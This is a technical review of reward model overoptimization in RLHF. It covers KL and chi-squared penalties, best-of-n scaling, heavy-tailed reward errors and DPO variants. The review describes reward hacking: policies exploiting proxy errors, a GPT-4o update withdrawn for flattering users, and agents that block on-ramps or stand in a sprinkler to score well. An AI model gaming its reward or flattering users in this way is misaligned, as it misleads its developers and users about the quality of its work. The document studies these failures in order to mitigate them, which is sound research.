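With larger proxies, the true reward peaks higher and at a larger KL. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β shrank as the proxy grew. The peak KL grows exponentially with α/β, so a modest change in β can move it a long way. Raising α/β from 2 to 3 moves it from 7.4 nats to 55. This is a reason not to reuse one reward model's KL budget for another.

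Policy size mattered much less, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters had less to gain from the optimization because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL as the other's, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same.

Proxies trained on more comparisons performed better, but no simple formula described the effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. With 2,000, the average validation loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 (log 2) for a model that always guesses 50 percent. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave a loss of 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655, so the improvement came mostly from the extra labels rather than the extra training steps.

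### The same KL from different methods

Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward peaks much later. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, estimates the difference from the published curves at roughly a factor of ten in KL. Best-of-n chooses among responses the starting policy already writes, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

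Some of that movement is unrelated to reward. If the starting policy opens one answer in a thousand with "Certainly!" and the new policy opens all of them that way, the KL divergence is at least log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. That is further than best-of-1,000 sampling moves the policy, yet the answers may be no better or worse. An important change can also produce only a small divergence. A policy that gives a dangerous answer 1 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent can be as little as 0.014 nats away.

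Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike when plotted against the proxy reward instead of the KL. Reinforcement learning starts with the larger gap between proxy and gold but eventually reaches a higher gold peak. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL works well for comparing runs of one method but should not be used to compare different methods. In an online discussion of the paper, they explained that they had used KL mostly because earlier work did. Finding the KL at which best-of-n peaks takes little compute, but a developer who used that KL as a limit for reinforcement learning would probably stop far too early.

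### The KL penalty as a way of stopping early

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, using a proxy and a policy of 1.2 billion parameters each, and found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL. At any given KL, the gold reward was the same with or without a penalty, so the penalty did not steer the policy toward better responses.

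The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but left the gold reward unchanged. The gap between them widened, so the penalized runs looked better than they were. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that the KL penalty only determined where on the gold-reward curve training ended. It tested one combination of model sizes and warns that the result could be "particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". PPO's own limit on each update also indirectly slows drift from the starting policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, for reasons that were unclear. The finding therefore doesn't show that KL penalties are useless. Stopping early is valuable when the gold reward is about to fall, but setting the penalty's strength to do this required separate information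 about where the peak was.

### A KL budget from the number of comparisons

One possible source is the amount of labeled data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain that depends on both the KL budget and the number of comparisons. They work with a simplified model:

- There is a fixed stock of possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
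- A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p.
- Labelers compare M pairs of responses. Whoever chooses the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the prompt that will come up later.
- The starting policy picks a relevant response without any information about rewards. The new policy can use the labels, but its average KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K.

The new policy's average gain in gold reward is then at most

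σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof shows separately that K and M each limit the gain. For K, it uses a general inequality: the average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old policy. Let f be t times the amount by which the reward exceeds its mean, for some positive number t. The old policy chooses without regard to reward, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

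gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2K). Even with perfect knowledge of the rewards, then, the gain can't grow faster than the square root of the KL, which explains the square root in the gold-reward curves.

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The labels carry no information about any others, so choosing one of those earns only the mean reward. Any gain has to come from compared responses that are relevant to the prompt. There are at most 2pM of these on average, and no policy can do better than always picking the best one. The expected maximum of N normal rewards exceeds the mean by at most σ·√(2·log N), and the same minimization over t gives this bound with 1 + 2pM in place of N. The limit holds for both noisy and exact labels, however the new policy uses them, so a better training method for the reward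 model can't get around it.

Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others. When p = 1, every compared response is a candidate answer to every prompt. When p is small, most labels are irrelevant to a given prompt. The table shows the largest KL the labels can support and the corresponding limit on the gain.

| Comparisons | KL, p = 1 | Gain, p = 1 | KL, p = 0.001 | Gain, p = 0.001 |
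|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 nats | 3.8σ | 0.8 nats | 1.3σ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | 5.2σ | 6.4 nats | 3.6σ |

With p = 1, collecting 500 times as many labels raises the attainable gain by only about 37 percent. With p = 0.001, the same increase nearly triples the gain, but 300,000 comparisons support less drift than 600 do with p = 1. The formula shows how a KL budget should grow with the data, but Aouad and colleagues do not estimate p for any real dataset, so it doesn't give a budget in nats for a particular training run.

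They also show that a policy can come close to the limit. Labelers compare every pair among √(2M) responses, about 775 when M is 300,000, to produce a complete ranking. The policy draws about e^K of the relevant ranked responses at random and picks the highest, much like best-of-n. For large K and M, its gain is close to the upper limit's formula with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the new term is about 6.7 nats, half of the 13.3 in the upper limit. The theory therefore determines the KL budget only to within a factor of two, and the gain to within a factor of √2.

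The theory, though, predicts that the gold reward levels off rather than falls. Its proxy is the best possible guess of each response's gold reward given the labels, so the proxy average equals the gold average for any policy that uses those labels, which means the proxy transports. When this proxy guides the policy, allowing more drift can't reduce the gold reward, but allowing more than log(1 + 2pM) nats doesn't increase it either. A trained reward model has no such guarantee. The gold reward may peak and fall well before that bound, so the bound can't be used to decide how much drift is safe.

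### Testing the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a public website where people compare chatbots, and built 300 pairs of responses for each, giving 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-n with each proxy to 128 other prompts, with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n up to 8,192.

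For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b·√(log M) fit this peak with an R² of 0.992. Curves based on √M and M fit much worse, with R² values of 0.803 and 0.571. The √(log M) form also fit well for larger proxies, with values of 0.989 and 0.972 for exact labels. When random noise reversed about a third of the labels, the values were still between 0.947 and 0.963. At least in this setup, additional comparisons seem to bring sharply diminishing returns.

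The evidence for the exact form is weaker. A curve based on log M, without the square root, reached 0.990 for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than the predicted form (0.954 against 0.951). The two forms are hard to distinguish because √(log M) differs from a straight line in log M by at most about 4 percent of its range between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and each fit used only ten proxies. For the larger proxies with exact labels, the predicted form fitted better, by a statistically significant margin.

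The test is also weak evidence about the size of the bound, because a and b are free parameters. The furthest best-of-n policy is 8.0 nats from the starting policy. With p = 1, about 1,500 comparisons would support that much drift, and the bound would be flat from there on. The measured gains kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons, so something tighter than the p = 1 bound must have limited them. M also grew only by adding prompts, from 2 in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts.

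Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. As an alternative to best-of-n, they used exponential tilting, which reweights the stored responses to imitate the ideal KL-penalized policy. Reinforcement learning uses KL very differently from best-of-n, so the budget may not carry over. The gold rewards weren't normally distributed for any of the four prompts they examined, and they used no human labels. They name human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

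### Direct preference training

Some methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one and uses a reference policy to limit the change. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these methods also overoptimize. They trained language models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries.

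The win rates rose and then fell with KL in the same way. Many runs with a loose KL limit performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, had a similar error. The difference between the two formulas may therefore not reflect a deep difference between the training methods.

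A small example from the same work shows how a policy can drift without a reward model to exploit. Suppose the data contain two responses, and each wins one comparison against the other. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy makes the two equally probable. It can give each a probability of one half, but the loss is just as low if it gives nearly all of its probability to a third response that nobody compared and splits the rest evenly between the two.

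### Human judgments and newer reward models

Few studies have measured these curves using human judgments. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies used synthetic gold rewards.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) is an exception. Crowdworkers supplied both the training comparisons and the final judgments, and the win rate rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. The best PPO policy won 55.1 percent of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, compared with 50.7 percent for best-of-1,024 and 44.3 percent for the starting policy. This matches the earlier finding that reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak than best-of-n. The curves plot win rate against proxy reward instead of KL, so they don't show how many nats the policy can drift before the win rate falls.

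The same experiments suggest that label noise contributes to the fall. The simulated labelers that reproduced it differed from one another and made random errors, as people do. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied all the training labels and judgments, the fall disappeared, even though its labels matched people's more often than the simulated labelers' did. Gao and colleagues used noise-free labels, so their peaks may come later than they would with human labels.

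Even human comparisons can miss what people want. Lambert gives the example of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew after three days because the model flattered users and agreed with almost anything. Its training included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Expert testers had said that the new version felt off, but it did well on offline benchmarks. Users in trials also preferred it, so a gold curve built from their preferences would have shown no fall.

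More recent work has used human ratings to measure the start of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, approximate the gain in human ratings at a small KL divergence K by A·√K + B·K. With d = √K this is the best-of-n formula again, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. But here the constants come from theory instead of curve fitting:

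A = √2 × (correlation between proxy and human ratings) × (standard deviation of human ratings).

If the correlation is 1, the first term equals σ·√(2K), the KL part of Aouad and colleagues' bound. A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 initially gives half that gain. B depends on how good the items with extreme proxy scores are, so two proxies with the same correlation can have different curves.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30 percent of a set of rated summaries, translations or stories, then predicted the effect of shifting weight toward high-scoring items in the other 70 percent. Using both constants gave smaller errors than using A alone. But they tested only up to 0.10 nats, about half the drift of best-of-2, and they reweighted existing texts instead of generating new ones. The results support the shape of the curve near the start but don't establish where it peaks. In a small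 DPO experiment scored with a reward model, the actual gain was about half the ideal gain at the same KL.

Current reward models are often language models that compare two responses and write a verdict, sometimes after reasoning about it. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of this kind, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold judge of short stories. They then used the trained judges to train story-writing policies with a version of DPO that keeps generating new pairs. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that answered directly, but in seven of eight matched settings they produced policies with a lower peak gold rating. In a separate comparison, a reasoning judge with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better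 policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3 percent. Accuracy on existing responses is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a reward model will be when a policy is optimized against it.

When Raychev and colleagues weakened the KL regularization by reducing its coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 points on a chess-style rating scale. The recorded KL at the peak rose from about 0.06 to 0.89 nats. These values are all below 1 nat, so the policies may have stayed in the range where gold reward still rises with KL. Raychev and colleagues had only smoothed KL values, which they say do not establish a safe threshold.

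High gold ratings did not guarantee good stories, either. In one of the settings where the direct-answer judge did better, 94 percent of the stories from the policy's best-rated version began with the same line. A different language model compared stories from the two kinds of training in two of the settings and picked those from training with the direct-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. Nobody collected human ratings of the stories.

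## KL penalties when reward errors have heavy tails

Developers limit a policy's KL divergence from its starting model partly to keep its outputs among those the reward model scores accurately. Whether this works depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. If such errors are rare enough, a small KL divergence keeps the average error small. If not, the average error on the policy's outputs can be enormous even when the KL divergence is close to zero. Penalizing the chi-squared divergence instead prevents this, but that penalty is hard to estimate for long responses and often stricter than necessary.

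### Two bounds on the average error

Let e be a response's proxy reward minus its gold reward. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between rewards, so we can shift the proxy by a constant to make e average zero under the data policy. Let σ be the standard deviation of e under the data policy, and let KL and chi-squared measure the current policy's distance from the data policy. The average of e under the current policy is how much the proxy overstates that policy's improvement over the data policy.

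The first bound comes from the inequality that limited the gain in gold reward in Aouad and colleagues' proof, now applied to the error. Suppose e has Gaussian-like tails, meaning that the logarithm of the average of exp(t·e) under the data policy is at most t²σ²/2 for every t. Then

average error ≤ σ·√(2·KL).

The second bound needs only a finite variance. The average error under the current policy equals the average of w·e under the data policy, where w is the importance weight. Since e averages zero there, this is also the average of (w − 1)·e. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The root mean square of w − 1 is the square root of chi-squared, the variance of the weights, so

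average error ≤ σ·√(chi-squared).

With σ = 0.5 and a KL of 2 nats, the KL bound is 1.0. If the proxy reward has risen by 1.5, the gold reward has risen by at least 0.5. The chi-squared bound can differ between policies with the same KL. Best-of-19 has a KL of 2.0 and a chi-squared of 8.8, which gives a bound of 1.5. A policy with the same KL and normally distributed log weights has a chi-squared of 53.6 and a bound of 3.7, so its gold reward could have fallen by as much as 2.2 while its proxy reward rose by 1.5.

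Errors with exponential tails, which fall off more slowly than a Gaussian's, lie between these cases. For them, the KL bound has an extra term, c·KL, where c measures the scale of the tail. With c = 0.5, the bound in the example doubles to 2.0. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* derives bounds of this type for the reward itself.

The σ in the KL bound must be large enough to satisfy the tail condition, and the standard deviation of e may be too small. In the three-response example, where the proxy overrates only C, by 3, e has a standard deviation of 0.9 under the starting policy. After centering, the current policy's average error is 1.2. The chi-squared bound is 1.21, which is almost exact. Using 0.9 as σ in the KL formula gives 0.93, which is below the actual average error. The smallest σ that satisfies the tail condition here is 1.28, which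 gives a valid bound of 1.32.

Both bounds also require σ and the divergence to refer to the same policy, the one whose responses people labeled. Suppose an evaluator measures σ on responses from another model, which writes C once in a thousand responses, and gets 0.09. Combining this σ with the current policy's chi-squared divergence from the starting model gives a "bound" of 0.13, but the error has actually grown by about 1.5. The same mistake can occur whenever the KL penalty's reference policy is not the data policy. Measuring σ under the current policy would make the bound unnecessary, because anyone with gold scores for those responses could compute the average error directly.

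### Large errors at a small KL

Now suppose that errors above t have probability t⁻³ for every t of at least 1. Their standard deviation is only 0.87, but about one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. Consider a new policy that draws from those responses 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves like the data policy. The KL divergence is

0.01·log(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99·log(0.99) ≈ 0.15 nats.

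The average error rises by about 15, because 1 percent of responses now have errors above 1,000, and those errors average 1,500. The KL formula with σ = 0.87 gives an upper bound of less than 0.5 for this increase. The chi-squared divergence is about 0.01²/10⁻⁹, or 100,000, which gives a bound of about 274, and the increase is within it.

Pushing the threshold higher makes the change cheaper in KL and more expensive in chi-squared:

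| Error threshold | Share of responses moved above it | Rise in average error | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | about 15 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | about 15 | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this happens for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target mean and any KL limit above zero, some other distribution has a mean above the target and a KL divergence from the original below the limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

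The proof generalizes the table. Moving a share c/t of the probability above a threshold t raises the average error by roughly c or more, and the resulting KL divergence is at most about (c/t) times −log P(e > t). For a Gaussian tail, −log P(e > t) grows like t², so the KL divergence grows with t. For an exponential tail, it grows like t, so the KL divergence stays constant. A heavy tail is defined as one that falls more slowly than any exponential, so −log P(e > t) grows more slowly than t and the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

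Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, which choose one token at a time. It still holds because appending a given token always produces the same text and the reward depends only on the finished response, so suitable token probabilities can reproduce any distribution over whole responses. If the gold reward has light tails but errors give the proxy reward heavy tails, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL near zero, but a gold reward no better than the starting model's.

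Increasing the penalty coefficient β does not help, because the KL penalty in the table goes to zero while the gain does not. A penalty of β times the chi-squared divergence does limit a policy's net gain from exploiting reward errors, to at most σ²/(4β), or about 1.9 when σ² = 0.75 and β = 0.1.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A run that samples a million responses has about a 0.1 percent chance of producing even one with an error above 1,000. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on training dynamics, and they consider it more likely that KL and proxy reward both grow large. They expect more trouble when developers cap the KL or steer it toward a fixed target. At a fixed KL, a policy can make its rare errors more extreme without making them more frequent, and this gains more proxy reward than improving its ordinary answers.

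Best-of-n is much less vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors because it can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of n. Raising the probability of a group of responses from one in a billion to 1 percent would require an n of at least ten million. Even if the proxy ranked responses purely by error, best-of-10 would raise the average error in this example by only about 1.5, at a KL of 1.4 nats.

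### The tails of real reward models

Whether this matters in practice depends on how heavy the tails of actual reward models are. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences written by the chat model Llama 2 7B.

The OpenAssistant scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's text both looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, because one outlier suggested a heavy tail but a standard estimator of tail weight was consistent with a light one. The scores for Llama's text are more relevant, because no developer starts from a model that writes random tokens.

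Random samples provide little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that wrote it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only about 0.026 in average reward. Selecting high-scoring responses from Llama's own output would gain far more at the same KL divergence.

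Catastrophic Goodhart therefore does not seem to have been a real danger for these two models. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The experiments also measured the tails of the proxy reward rather than of its errors, and light-tailed rewards are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof.

Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit if the gold reward has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of it. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, the gold reward peaked and then fell. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that errors and gold reward are not independent. In one of their examples, gold rewards follow a standard normal distribution, and the proxy makes errors only on responses with a gold reward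 between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of gold reward, yet very high proxy scores come almost entirely from these mediocre responses.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise describe common open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavier tails, they made the tails heavier artificially in one experiment and attacked reward models with adversarial token sequences in another. In both, penalties based on higher-order Rényi divergences kept the proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did. Their theory covers tails that fall like exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, where a fixed Rényi budget limits the average reward. It does not cover the t⁻³ tail, but the simpler chi-squared bound still works there.

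### Correlated proxies

A reward model's σ is hard to measure, but developers may have some idea of how well the model's scores correlate with the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking using this correlation. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward over a base policy's behavior is r, where r is above zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition excludes proxies that had no positive correlation to begin with, and it allows the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount on behavior that the base policy rarely or never shows.

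Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r)·(proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·chi-squared)).

The proof is similar to that of the chi-squared bound. The standardized proxy equals r times the standardized true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − r², and the remainder's average under the new policy can't exceed √((1 − r²)·chi-squared). Subtracting this limit from the standardized proxy gain and dividing by r gives the result. The result suggests training on the proxy reward minus λ·√(chi-squared), where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so the penalty can be weaker when r is higher.

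Outside chatbots, they apply the penalty to the distribution of states and actions that a policy reaches over time, called its occupancy measure, rather than to its choices in each state. A slightly lower insulin dose at every step may look like a small change in actions but eventually cause dangerous blood sugar levels. For a language model that writes one response to a prompt, the two penalties are equivalent.

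Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments:

- **Traffic:** the proxy rewards average speed instead of short commutes. Without a penalty, self-driving cars block the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway moves faster.
- **Pandemic:** the proxy omits the political cost of lockdown decisions.
- **Glucose:** the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin over the patient's health.
- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters plants in a small grid, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears watered.
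- **Language model:** a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one the truth.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty coefficient for each method. Higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
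| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Outside the language model, penalizing occupancy instead of actions usually helped more than replacing KL with chi-squared. In the pandemic environment, the best penalized result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the states alone. For the language model, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, but the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so this is weak evidence that chi-squared reaches a higher peak. Chi-squared penalties did tend to work over a wider range of coefficients. This would help developers because Laidlaw and colleagues needed the true reward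 to identify the best coefficient, and a developer would not have it.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

A reward model can have a small error on its training distribution and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose it is correct except on one response in 10,000, which it overrates by 2. Its average error is 0.0002, but an unrestricted policy may write that response every time. Theorists measure the damage as regret, the gap in true reward between a good available policy and the one that training produces. Low error does not ensure low regret, because the error is averaged over responses from the policy that generated the training data, while regret depends on what the new policy writes.

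Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give an example in which a reward model agrees perfectly with its data but is still wrong. The starting policy writes a safe response, with reward 0.5, half the time. It writes each of two rare responses, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. All remaining responses have reward 0. With reasonable probability, neither rare response appears in any comparison, so a reward model that swaps their rewards fits the data as well as the correct one.

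Suppose n = 1,000, the penalty coefficient is 0.05, and training picks the swapped reward model. The best KL-penalized policy then writes the bad rare response about 96 percent of the time and has an average true reward of 0.02. Adding a chi-squared penalty with the same coefficient gives a policy that writes the safe response more than 99 percent of the time and raises the average true reward to 0.50.

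Raising the KL coefficient to 0.1 mostly fixes this example, giving an average reward of 0.43. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt, on which a strong KL penalty prevents the policy from fully adopting the better answer, so no coefficient does well on both prompts. Even with the best coefficient, regret shrinks only as 1/log n, compared with 1/√n for their method.

That method, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one line of DPO. DPO's loss depends on the difference in β·log w between the preferred and rejected responses, where w is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Huang and colleagues replace log w with w + log w, which corresponds to penalizing both chi-squared and KL divergence. They also clip the resulting difference between the two responses. With rewards between 0 and R, the largest w under the ideal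 KL-penalized policy can be of order exp(R/β), compared with 1 + R/β when the chi-squared penalty is added. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these values are about 22,000 and 11.

The penalty includes a KL term because a chi-squared penalty alone can set the probability of low-reward responses to exactly zero, which invalidates the algebra that lets DPO avoid training a separate reward model.

The guarantee depends on a coverage coefficient, C = 1 + chi-squared, which is also the reciprocal of the ESS fraction. With a suitable β, the method's regret against any comparison policy is at most about

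constant × √(C·log(N/δ)/n),

where C belongs to the comparison policy, N is the number of policies that training could choose from and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The method therefore competes with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover others badly. Guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that training could have chosen. By this formula, matching best-of-256, with C = 128, takes about 56 times as many comparisons as matching best-of-4, with C = 2.3.

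The guarantee requires that the comparisons come from the reference policy and follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that the set of candidate policies include the ideal penalized one. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards, so the guarantee shows how the data requirement scales but doesn't give a usable number of comparisons. The best β also depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have this kind of guarantee if preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

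The method was tested by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

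At the usual DPO setting (first row), the difference is within the noise. The benefit appears when developers train for too long or set β too low. Part of the benefit comes from a stronger penalty, since the chi-squared method stayed closer to the reference policy in KL at the same β. The method still overoptimized at β = 0.05, where its win rate fell by 8.5 points between one and four passes.

### The costs of a chi-squared penalty

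Reinforcement learning has to estimate the penalty from the current policy's own responses. The KL estimate averages log w, the sum of the tokens' log-ratios, while the chi-squared estimate averages w itself, which varies far more. In the earlier example of 500 slightly more probable tokens, log w is about 5 and w is about 145.

If the log weights are normally distributed and the KL is 2 nats, estimating the KL to within 10 percent takes about 100 responses, while estimating the average weight to within 10 percent takes about 5,400. At 10 nats, the KL takes about 20 responses and the average weight about 50 billion. The estimate of the average weight also tends to be too low, because the sample usually misses the responses with the largest weights. Clipping makes the penalty more stable but weakens it on those responses.

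Occupancy penalties for agents add another source of error. Their chi-squared divergence has no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it from the output of a second network, trained to distinguish the current policy's behavior from the base policy's. The penalty's quality therefore depends on that network.

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound can also be too conservative. Suppose the proxy and true rewards are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. The true gain from best-of-n, in standard deviations, is then always 0.8 times the proxy gain, so best-of-n never reduces the true reward. The bound guarantees a gain of 0.44 standard deviations for best-of-4 and 0.19 for best-of-16, but nothing for best-of-32, where the actual gain is about 1.66. A developer who stopped increasing n when the bound no longer guaranteed a gain would miss further improvement in the true reward.

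Chi-squared also penalizes harmless changes heavily. For the policy that learned to open every answer with "Certainly!", chi-squared is at least 999. With σ = 0.5, the bound then allows an average error of about 16, even if the reward model scores the new openings perfectly. The bound has to cover the worst case because it uses only the variance of the errors, not which responses have them.

### KL penalties in 2025 and 2026

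*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* used an adaptive KL penalty, in which a controller raised β when the measured KL was above a chosen target and lowered it when the KL was below, by at most 2 percent per update. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert says that practitioners have since returned to small fixed coefficients, and that many reasoning runs use no penalty. One open training library uses a fixed β of 0.05.

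Developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty so that the model could learn more. When rewards are less prone to overoptimization, staying near the starting model offers less protection and may prevent useful changes. Lambert describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained without the penalty (β = 0) for about a million episodes. Its reward climbed while its KL from the starting model rose and then fluctuated, which Lambert calls healthy.

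Developers have also dropped the KL penalty when training models that use tools over many steps. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and the training recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have no reference policy. When the TMax team tested a small KL penalty in their recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, it made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero in the final recipe.

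These agents fail mainly because the current policy drifts from the behavior policy, which generated the batch, rather than from the starting model. In the TMax runs, instability was absent when tasks took fewer than 5 turns and grew when they took more than 10. Developers have responded by limiting drift from the behavior policy, but these limits address only sampling error.

Researchers are looking for better penalties for methods that still use a learned reward model. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) argues that KL is not robust enough when the reward model must extrapolate from sparse data. It analyzes a broad family of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared.

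*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) instead tests resetting the reference policy. Training runs in stages, and each stage uses the previous stage's final policy as its reference. In theory, k stages with a penalty of β should produce the same policy as a single run with a penalty of β/k, because the exponential factors from the stages multiply. In the experiment, the proxy rewards were roughly equal, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. This complicates Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping, since two procedures that should in theory give the same policy gave policies of different quality.

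Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyze a penalty closer to the ones developers compute. They show that the error from reward shift is at most √(1 + chi-squared) times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution. Their bound has an extra 1 compared with the earlier one because they don't assume that errors average to zero. Collecting comparisons closer to the current policy's behavior can reduce this bound, but collecting more responses from the current policy doesn't.

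The chi-squared divergence in the bound also includes changes in the prompts. Suppose half of users' prompts concern a topic that made up only 5 percent of the reward model's training prompts. The bound is then about 2.3 times the training error, even if the policy has not changed. A KL penalty on responses doesn't measure this shift.

Tang and colleagues also study clipping each response's log-ratio before computing the KL penalty. Clipping reduces noise but changes the objective, which introduces a bias that more data doesn't remove. To balance noise against bias, they suggest clipping a smaller fraction of responses as the sample grows. For 10,000 prompts with four responses each, their formula gives about 4.4 percent at 95 percent confidence.

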